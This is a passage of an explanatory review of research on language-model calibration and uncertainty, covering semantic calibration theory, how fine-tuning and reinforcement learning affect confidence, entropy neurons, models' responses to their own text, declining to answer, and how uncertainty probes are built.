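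The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to start with the first token. Let g(w) be the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if the next token is w. Multiplying the top class by a factor λ changes the next-token probabilities to:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) × [1 − g(w) + λ g(w)]

With λ = 0.64, the opening token "Paris" gets a factor of 0.64 and "Rome" a factor of 1. "It's", which leads to Paris 70 per cent of the time, gets a factor of 0.75. A network that already has g can easily compute these factors, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit is enough. Computing g is the hard part, because the network must predict the answer before writing it.

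According to this theory, a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This prediction does not require identifying the correct answer, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses similar logic to reach a broader result. It considers tests for distinguishing k tokens of a model's output from k tokens of real text after the same opening. If a test succeeds with an advantage of a, some change to the model lowers its loss by at least a²/4k per token. So if making a model slightly larger barely lowers its loss, no test up to a certain size can distinguish its output from real text with a large advantage. If tests of that size can check what an answer means, such as whether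 it means Paris, then the frequencies of meanings in the model's output must also be close to those in real text.

The proof is for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current models, and its bound on running time grows exponentially with k. I therefore take it as evidence that the link is possible in principle.

 

### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contain mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after writing out their working (chain-of-thought reasoning).

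| Model | Immediate answer | After chain-of-thought reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. They made far more mistakes, but their confidence was lower to match. Their calibration also changed little between answering in a phrase and answering in a sentence, as the theory predicts if models are calibrated about meanings.

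Base models become underconfident when they reason before answering. When a model works through a GSM8K problem many times, its most common answer is almost always right, but that answer gets a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. The same models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the underconfidence doesn't come from the mathematics itself. It arises because reasoning helps most when a model can't predict its answer in advance, which is when the condition for calibration fails.

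To test the condition directly, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the original model's distribution of answers straight from a GSM8K question. The original model tended to be well calibrated where this prediction was accurate. However, the test had only 15 combinations of model and answer style. The poor predictions came from chain-of-thought reasoning and from the smallest model answering in sentences, so most of the correlation repeats the contrast in the table.

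The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reasoning or after reward-based training, but it doesn't rule calibration out, so miscalibration in those cases is weak evidence for the theory. The results for immediate answers from base models are stronger evidence, because widespread miscalibration there would have counted against the theory.

Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike most of the training data. If most of the text on a subject repeats a mistake, a model that matches the text will repeat it too. The theory therefore does not rule out the errors that sampling misses because the model makes them in every sample.

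### What further training does

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses also minimises log loss, so the argument for calibration still applies. Later stages use preferences or rewards instead. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The third version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

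Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, the first is right 60 per cent of the time, and the model cannot tell which is right in a given case. If it gives the first answer with probability p, log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. A reward of 1 for each correct answer averages 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Training on that reward therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time.

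*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks this during reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while a measure of its calibration error on AIME 2024 problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already poorly calibrated, probably because Alibaba applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3 models before releasing them, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out.

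That second paper found that supervised fine-tuning could restore calibration afterwards. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 for its supervised models, compared with 0.135 after reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) identifies one reason ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't correct poor calibration. Nearly all of the model's sampled attempts have high confidence, so there are no well-calibrated attempts to reinforce.

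*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward bonus for agreement among correct attempts and disagreement among incorrect ones, and reports that confidence based on semantic entropy becomes better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding correctness alone, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Entropy over long texts

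Semantic calibration applies to answers short enough to sort into classes. For longer text, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Steven Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines whether a model's entropy over its own text equals its log loss on human text. At temperature 1, this means comparing the average surprise of the two kinds of text under the model. Generated text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

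Base models from four families continued the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program for up to 1,024 more tokens. Their log loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. Their entropy on the generated continuations kept rising, well above the log loss.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. The preceding text is always real during training, but during generation it includes the model's own tokens, and one odd choice makes the next tokens harder to predict. If a model's distribution has a KL divergence of ε from the true one, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as ε + √(εt), so even a small ε allows the gap to grow with t.

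Calibration on ordinary text barely improves with model size. Cao and colleagues found that calibration error falls roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have 11 per cent less error on text and about half as much on code. Newer model families did somewhat better on text, with an exponent of about −0.13, or 26 per cent less error for the same increase in size.

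Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the chance of this is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. Code has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The stories have an α of 1.11, which gives −0.10. The chance falls more slowly for the stories because there are always more rare tokens left to encounter. The measured exponents are fairly close to these, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

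It may seem odd that pretraining leaves this error in place if it finds all the easy improvements. In theory, applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would correct the entropy without raising the loss, but it would require a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues derive a version that works one token at a time:

p′(w) ∝ p(w)^(1 + α) × exp(−α H(w))

Here α is a fitted weight, unrelated to the power law, and H(w) is the entropy of the rest of the text if the next token is w. They prove that this calibrates a model without increasing its loss, if one can train accurate predictors of H. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. The difficulty resembles the one with g, because in both cases the correction depends on what the model will go on to write.

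Developers reduce entropy by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 brought entropy closer to log loss, but they also raised log loss, because human text contains many tokens to which the adjusted model assigns very low probability. Instruction tuning had the same two effects. It left the largest models with too little entropy, although the relationship with size varied between model families.

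### Does the remaining entropy carry more meaning?

Fine-tuning removes much of the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, but it might reduce variation in phrasing more than variation in meaning. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) looked for evidence of this in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing.

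For each prompt, they calculated the entropy rate (the average entropy per token) and the semantic diversity of the answers. To measure diversity, they used another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaged the cosine distance between pairs of vectors. They used a regression to relate diversity to entropy rate, controlling for answer length, task, prompt and model family.

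The slope, in log-odds, was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, or 2.9 times as steep. If the average distance starts at 0.30, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy rate would increase it to 0.46 for a base model and 0.76 for a fine-tuned one.

A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a stronger correlation, because data can scatter just as widely around a steep line as around a shallow one. This result therefore doesn't establish Cheng and colleagues' claim that the correlation nearly tripled in strength. The ratio of the slopes was between 2.8 and 5.2 in most of their checks, which included other ways of computing the vectors and prompts with five examples. It fell to 1.68 when they had a language model group the answers by meaning and compared models on the same prompt. This check is the closest to semantic entropy, so 1.68 is probably the better guide for uncertainty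 estimation.

The range of the data could also explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning reduced the effective number of choices per token in all 12 comparisons of model and task, by 6 to 82 per cent. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, fine-tuned models would show a steeper slope even if the underlying relationship were the same. The instruction-tuned models had also been through several kinds of training, so the result can't be attributed to reinforcement learning specifically. Diverse answers also aren't necessarily wrong, as when a model is asked to name any European city.

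Cheng and colleagues also found that longer answers had lower entropy per token in most of the base models' tasks, which seems to conflict with the growing entropy that Cao and colleagues observed. The sampling method probably explains some of this, because they allowed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which excludes many of the rare tokens that could send a text off course. When Cheng and colleagues raised the limit to 5,000, the correlation between length and entropy per token for the Llama base model's stories rose from −0.24 to 0.20.

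### Rewording the question

If a model's uncertainty depended only on a question's meaning, rewording the question would not change the distribution of its answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with paraphrases such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". They drew 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six, and used the spread of the answers' meanings to predict errors. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions.

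| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.692 | 0.720 |

Several wordings improved the scores of the chat model and GPT-3.5, both trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but made almost no difference to the base model. Cox and colleagues describe these AUROC scores as calibration, which AUROC does not measure. All three models are now old.

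The base model was still sensitive to wording. With two wordings and six answers from each, differences between wordings accounted for 34 per cent of the variance on TriviaQA, compared with 38 per cent for the chat model. Sampling noise alone would have produced about 17 per cent.

This is compatible with semantic calibration. A model could be 80 per cent confident on one set of wordings and right 80 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent confident on another set and right 60 per cent of the time, and so be calibrated on both. But because the sampled distribution depends partly on how the question is phrased, calibration doesn't prove, even in a base model, that there is a single underlying uncertainty about what the question means.

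## Does the network represent its own uncertainty, and does it use it?

A model can give calibrated answers even if nothing in the network represents its uncertainty. Its probability may be spread over several answers simply because none has much more support than the others. Researchers need two kinds of experiment to find out whether the network also holds an estimate of its uncertainty and whether it uses that estimate.

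Decoding experiments test whether a simple predictor can recover a quantity from hidden states. This test can be easy to pass. For example, the final hidden state determines the next-token distribution, so token entropy can always be recovered from it in principle. Intervention experiments change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. A decodable quantity may have no effect on the output, either because no later part of the network responds to it or because the predictor relied on something correlated with it.

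### Neurons that adjust confidence

The best-understood mechanism for adjusting confidence comes from small, old models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how a handful of "entropy neurons" work in GPT-2 Small. A neuron is a single unit of a feedforward network. It adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, in proportion to its activation.

Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large vectors, yet these vectors have almost no direct effect on the logits. That is odd, because training penalises large weights, so weights that did nothing should have shrunk. Their effect is indirect:

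1. The neuron adds its vector to the final hidden state, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. The matrix that turns this state into logits barely responds to about a dozen directions, and the neuron's vector lies almost entirely within them.
2. Before the matrix multiplication, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the hidden state by the standard deviation of its entries. The neuron has made the state longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number.
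3. The part of the state that does affect the logits shrinks, and all the logits shrink by about the same factor.

The result is nearly the same as raising the temperature. If the neuron's contribution doubles the length of the hidden state, the logits halve. For the textbook distribution over "all", "the", "your" and "that", this would raise the entropy from 1.21 to 1.34 nats and leave "all" as the most likely word. When the neuron is less active, the distribution sharpens.

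To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the change in loss for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in four other model families, including Llama 2.

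One of these neurons hedges the model's predictions, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss.

The neuron also responds to repetition. When a passage appears twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict that the text will continue the same way, which makes the model very confident. Holding the neuron's activation at its first-copy level during the second copy cut entropy by up to 70 per cent. Disabling three induction heads brought the activation close to that level. In this case, the results link repetition in the context to the entropy of the output through the induction heads and the neuron.

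But these neurons are in the last layer, with no attention step after them, so they can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token the program samples. If the program always takes the most likely token, they have almost no effect on what the model writes.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. These frequencies are a sensible basis for guessing the next token when the context gives little help. In Pythia 410M, a small open-weight model, the output distribution tended to be closer to the training frequencies when entropy was high. One neuron moves the distribution closer to them by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts those tokens too often.

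Later work suggests that entropy neurons are only part of how models regulate confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, which are overconfident and in which entropy neurons cannot work. Disabling the top three entropy neurons in an ordinary GPT-2 Medium gave it the same entropy as the version without LayerNorm, but a 2 per cent difference in loss remained. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) splits hidden states into components differently. Some components in the directions that barely affect the logits shifted entropy substantially, while others had a negligible effect.

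*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. The two sets largely overlap and have similar weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between the models. That conclusion seems too strong, because the same neurons could be more or less active after post-training, and comparing weights would not show this.

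### A model's response to its own text

Llama-3.1-70B has much lower token entropy on its own chat replies than on web text, but this could be due to the format as much as the authorship. To separate these effects, G. and Lindsey gave five chat models one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama, this held whether the text appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without chat formatting, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

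A model's own samples necessarily have low surprise, because it samples tokens to which it assigns high probability. Their entropy is less certain to be low, because entropy is measured before the next token is chosen. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts.

The effect grows with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training:

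| Stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After direct preference optimisation | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower still in all three formats |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation were enough to produce the effect, although neither method trains on text that the model samples as it learns. G. and Lindsey describe the effect as implicit recognition of the model's own writing. It may be closer to familiarity, since post-training repeatedly rewards one style of reply and text in that style then leads to confident predictions. Consistent with this, Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and processed the text as its default assistant character. Entropy was higher when Llama processed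 its own text as a different character from the one it had used to write it.

### Surprise changes entropy

One way to explain the low entropy is that the network keeps track of how surprising recent tokens were and becomes more confident when they were unsurprising. To test this, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with output entropy H, appended one token with surprise S, and measured the entropy H′ of the next distribution. Repeating this with likely and unlikely tokens gave an approximately linear relation:

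(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The fraction (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when a token's surprise S equals the model's entropy H. The slope a was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The intercept β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat entropy fell even after a token with exactly the expected surprise.

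However, the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, while the web measurements came from ordinary passages. Some of the fall might reflect how replies begin, because the first word often determines the form of the sentence and makes the second word easier to predict.

The slope also helps explain what happens at other temperatures. At temperature 1, excess surprise averages to zero. At a lower temperature, the tokens are less surprising than the model's unadjusted distribution implies, so entropy should fall as they accumulate. It did fall in the base model, and it rose at a high temperature.

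G. and Lindsey then looked for entropy and surprise in the hidden states. They sorted the states at layer 21 of 80 by each quantity, divided them into bins and averaged each bin. The averages formed orderly curves, so both quantities were easy to decode. But the curves for the model's own replies were nearly perpendicular to those for text by others, even when the model and chat format were the same. A probe fitted to text by others might therefore fail on the model's own replies.

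Steering towards the average for a given bin tested whether these directions had any effect on the output.

| | Entropy directions | Surprise directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Distance moved towards the bin's average | 1.5 times the full distance | Half the distance |
| Change in output entropy | 0.04 nats in chat, 0.06 on web text | About as large as the range of the bins |

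The entropy bins spanned 0.93 nats, so an effective direction should have changed the output entropy by about that much. The network evidently has a decodable representation of its entropy that has very little effect on the output, and a representation of surprise that has a large effect.

The surprise test used a different direction, but it also steered more than twice as many layers, including later ones, though it moved the states a shorter distance at each. Repeating both tests on the same layers would show how much of the difference in results remains. Other directions, or later layers, may still control entropy despite the weak result in layers 4 to 20. Some part of the network must control it, because the final hidden state determines the output's entropy.

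### Reporting that text was supplied

Chat models can also say whether their reply was prefilled, meaning that someone else wrote the beginning of it. G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50 per cent chance of prefilling, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether its reply had been prefilled. The experiments suggest that Llama's judgement relies on a mechanism other than the surprise signal, even though that signal seems an obvious basis for it.

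The researchers replaced the information stored at the user's question, which attention draws on later, with information from a related question. For example, a model asked to "think of a food" might have its answer prefilled with an opening about haggis. The model reported a prefill when the original information was in place, but usually stopped doing so when the information came from a request to describe haggis. In four of five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 56 and 99 per cent to below 1 per cent. In the fifth, it fell to 16 per cent.

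The reverse change produced false reports of prefilling in all eight topics, for at least one timing of the replacement. It could work even just before the verdict, after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with an intention stored at the question, and to do so only when it has to give a verdict.

To test whether surprise was involved, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into a part within the entropy and surprise directions and a part outside them. The part within those directions did not change the verdict, and the part outside them reproduced the full effect. A model's statement about its own state can therefore depend on signals unrelated to its token entropy, so the two may disagree.

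### Entropy on request

Models can also change their entropy when instructed to. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (2026) tests open models by instructing them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible when choosing between two options with no correct answer. Several shifted their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit instructions worked better.

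Comparing hidden states under the two instructions gave a direction that also changed entropy when the researchers added it without any instruction. This is compatible with the weak steering that G. and Lindsey found, because that steering used a direction separating contexts in which entropy happens to be high or low. The direction derived from the instructions separates requests for high or low entropy, so it may capture something closer to a goal, which later layers carry out.

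The experiment is good evidence that a model can control its output probabilities, but little evidence that it knows when it is uncertain. A model could spread its probability evenly between two options when a user asks it to, and still fail to do so when it doesn't know an answer.

### Bends in the path of hidden states

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, looked at how hidden states change from token to token. At a given layer, the states for successive tokens form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. If vₖ is the step from token k to token k + 1, the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

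cₖ = arccos[(vₖ₊₁ · vₖ) / (|vₖ₊₁| |vₖ|)]

A straight path has an angle of zero. A network should be able to predict the next state more easily by extending a straight path, so a sharp bend should go with higher entropy. King and colleagues averaged the angle over three recent points and compared it with token entropy in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

The correlation peaked at about 0.15, in the middle layers, so curvature accounts for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in entropy, which is too little for it to be useful as an uncertainty estimate by itself. But the relationship was consistent, and in Pythia it appeared early in training, at the same time as the paths became straighter.

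The interventions are more informative. The researchers shifted one hidden state by a fifth of the length of its next step, in 300 different ways per token, and measured how curvature and entropy changed. The two changes were reliably related when the shift was along directions in which the path had recently been moving, but not when it was in random directions or in the directions in which hidden states vary most overall.

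King and colleagues take this as evidence that curvature influences entropy selectively. The result also suggests that curvature may not be the cause. If it were, bending the path in any direction should have had some effect, since they had adjusted for differences in the size of the bends. The recent directions of the path probably carry information about the text that later layers use, and moving along them changes curvature as a side effect.

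They also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with a penalty on curvature. The penalty lowered entropy slightly without making the models worse at predicting text. Rewarding curvature raised entropy on two of three datasets. The comparison covered only sentences where training had changed curvature as intended, so the average effect over all text could be even smaller.

### Where confidence in an answer comes from

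These results all concern how spread out the next-token distribution is. Confidence in a factual answer is a task state and could depend on other parts of the network.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether the parts that produce an answer also produce the information about its reliability. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each question to predict how often the model would answer correctly, based on 32 attempts. They then used causal tracing, which compares three runs:

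1. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally.
2. In the corrupted run, zeros replace the input vectors for the subject of the question, such as "Google Street View".
3. In the restored run, the subject is still missing, but the researchers put back the clean hidden state at one location.

A location matters for answering if restoring it brings back the right answer, and for confidence if restoring it brings back the probe's original estimate. Teplica and colleagues predicted that each restoration would recover the same proportion of the right answer's probability as of the probe's estimate. In eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this rule explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the probability of the right answer for most questions.

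They also disabled whole attention and feedforward layers, one at a time. Changes in the probe's estimate matched changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the match was much looser, explaining a median of 33 per cent of the variation.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the network largely handle both tasks. The overlap is real, but some of it comes from the experiment's design, because removing the subject removes information that any judgement about the question would need. A probe that predicted whether the question was about a company would probably recover at many of the same locations. Their probe is also not part of the model, so an effect on its output does not show that the model uses the information.

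In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model rates its confidence in its own answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose a rating from a list of confidence classes. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might already have stored an estimate just after the answer.

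The evidence favours storage. Steering at the line break right after the answer changed the rating, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final token before the rating also changed it, but mainly at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the information moves from the line break to the final token.

The stored information also appears to be specifically about confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues moved the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the rating fell. Swapping states between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. So, contrary to Kim and colleagues' claim, an estimate the model has not put into words can affect what it writes later.

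The storage account is incomplete. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed about 21 per cent of ratings, compared with about 10 per cent for an irrelevant position. The difference is clear, but most ratings did not change, so other routes probably carry the same information.

Steering at the position that produces the first token of the answer had no effect on the rating, and six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in ratings. This does not necessarily conflict with the shared parts that Teplica and colleagues found, because their probe predicted success from the question alone, whereas Gemma was rating a particular answer that it could attend to. A model could well use its answering machinery to predict success and a later check to rate a given answer.

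Kumaran and colleagues could also decode confidence and correctness at positions where steering had no effect, including the token just after the line break. A successful probe at such a position would not show what information the model uses.

### Declining to answer

A change in a model's behavior would be a stronger sign that it uses its uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), another study with the same lead author, gave models multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with a fifth option to decline.

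GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 per cent of the time, and did so more often on questions where it had previously put less probability on its chosen answer. This confidence predicted whether the model would decline far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

But the model did not use its confidence very efficiently. Accuracy rose only from 63.7 per cent on all questions to 69.1 per cent on those it chose to answer. The same confidence scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Answering only the 43 per cent of questions with the highest scores would probably have given an accuracy of about 90 per cent.

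Kumaran and colleagues ran a causal test by steering Gemma 3 27B. They built the steering vector from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, where the margin is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The model declined 66.5 per cent of the time when steered towards low margins and 7.0 per cent when steered towards high margins. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering.

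This analysis is close to circular. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining had a higher probability than every answer. A vector built from that difference should change how often the model declines, even if it represents only a preference for the fifth option.

As steering raised the share of questions answered from 33.5 to 93 per cent, accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If the model's answers to the original questions stayed the same, it was right on about 51 per cent of the additional ones. The additional questions were somewhat harder for it, as expected if the vector represents uncertainty, but the difference is small.

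Models also responded when told to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold. At least for Gemma, the effect depended on the wording. The original prompt barely worked, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most reliably at the highest threshold.

### Can an informative signal be inert?

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, argues that token entropy could predict errors perfectly and still be "causally inert". The argument distinguishes two roles for an uncertainty measure U. It is descriptive if it carries information about the system's errors ε, and regulatory if it affects either the change in the system's state, ΔS, or the energy the system spends. In terms of mutual information I, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about another:

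- descriptive: I(U; ε) > 0
- regulatory, through the state: I(U; ΔS) > 0

A deployed model's weights do not change while it generates text, so the change in the weights is always zero, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. The energy for one run of the network depends on its design and the length of the context, not on how good the prediction is. For example, a choice between two tokens with logits of 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one with logits of 4.6 and 0 has an entropy of 0.06 nats, but both take the same computation.

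The proof is valid, but it counts only the weights as the system's state, although Gamal Eldin's definition also includes "any persistent memory". By that standard, everything a model computes during a conversation is inert, including its representation of the question. But the information a model stores at each position lasts for the whole reply, and replacing it changed Llama's answers about prefilling. Gamal Eldin accepts that the result may not hold if behaviour within a context counts.

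A fairer test is whether changing the uncertainty, with the weights fixed, changes the later text. Token entropy passes this test when the program samples at temperature 1. Higher entropy makes the sampled token more surprising on average, and a more surprising token raises the entropy of the next distribution. This effect passes through the sampled token, so it does not require the network to take its own entropy as an input. The effect mostly disappears if the program always takes the most likely token, because flattening the distribution does not change which token that is. The claim therefore holds in a limited form, since entropy can be informative but have almost no effect under some ways of choosing tokens, while other representations of confidence still affect what the model writes.

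Gamal Eldin also measured GPT-4o-mini's average token entropy on three sets of 1,000 mathematics problems. The model solved 95.0, 81.9 and 61.8 per cent of them, but its average entropies were nearly the same, at 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats. These averages include every routine token in the solutions and do not show whether right and wrong answers to similar problems differ in entropy. An earlier version of the paper equated a lack of correlation between entropy and accuracy with a lack of regulation, but Gamal Eldin has since withdrawn that claim, so the measurements neither support nor weaken the proof.

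Reasoning models pose the hardest problem for the energy part of the argument, because they may write more when a problem is difficult, and every extra token uses energy. Gamal Eldin replies that the weights remain fixed and that each operation still uses the same amount of energy. This preserves the definition, but spending longer on a doubtful answer is still an obvious way for uncertainty to change a model's behaviour.

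## How is an uncertainty probe built?

An uncertainty probe turns a hidden state into a probability, such as the chance that the model's answer is right. The network stays unchanged, so a probe needs only a set of labelled hidden states and a regression that an ordinary computer can fit. Most researchers follow the same steps:

1. Choose a target, the property the probe should predict.
2. Run the model on several hundred questions or more, and give each one a label for the target.
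3. Choose a token position and a layer, and save the hidden state there for every question.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the label from the hidden state, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Apply the probe to questions that played no part in the earlier choices.
6. Report AUROC on those questions.

### The linear model and its loss

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it computes:

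p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and b is a constant. The sum w · h + b can take any value, and σ maps it to a probability between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the w and b that minimise a loss over N labelled examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes it out for a probe that detects grammatical sentences, and uncertainty probes use the same form:

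L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + α |w|²

The label yᵢ is 1 or 0. The first term is the average surprise of the labels under the probe's predictions. If the label is 1, the surprise is 0.11 nats for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 nats for a prediction of 0.1. The second term is the penalty, called L2 regularisation.

Hidden states are so large that a probe can easily fit noise. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 444 programming tasks, each with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. When there are more numbers per example than examples, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real signal. The penalty discourages extreme weights, and researchers usually set its strength α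 by trying several values on questions not used to fit the probe.

Some papers add a second safeguard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, first compresses the hidden states with principal component analysis, keeping only the directions along which they vary most.

That paper also keeps all the examples from one question together when it splits the data, so the probe is tested only on new questions. If a dataset had ten answers to each question and a random split put seven in the training set and three in the test set, a probe could score well by recognising questions the model usually gets wrong, without learning anything that applies to a new question.

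### Where to read the hidden state

A probe at the last token of the prompt predicts how well the model will answer, so a program can use it to decide whether the model should answer. A probe at the end of the answer can also use what the model wrote. Kossen and colleagues predicted semantic entropy from both positions and found the earlier one only slightly worse. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares four positions, including the first token after the answer and, as a control, the third token of the question.

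The best layer to probe depends on the length of the answer, what the probe predicts, and the model. Kossen and colleagues found that AUROC tended to rise towards the last layers for answers of a few words, but more often peaked in the middle layers for full sentences. They attribute the middle peak to the last layers being used mainly to predict the next token, which is often a matter of grammar. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, they chose layers 28 to 32 for predicting semantic entropy and 12 to 16 for correctness. In Llama 2 70B, the best layers for both were near the end.

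There is no general rule for choosing the layer and position, so researchers try many combinations. Two positions and 80 layers give 160 possible probes. The best one will look better than it is if researchers use the same questions to choose it and to test it, so they need a separate set of questions for choosing.

### Correctness and the chance of knowing

Four targets are common, and they measure different things.

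| Target | Label | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether one answer was right | This answer resembles answers marked right |
| P(IK) | Share of sampled answers that were right | The model usually gets questions like this right |
| Semantic entropy | Whether sampled answers varied a lot in meaning | The model would give conflicting answers |
| A larger model's confidence | Whether a larger model was sure of the next token | A larger model could predict this token |

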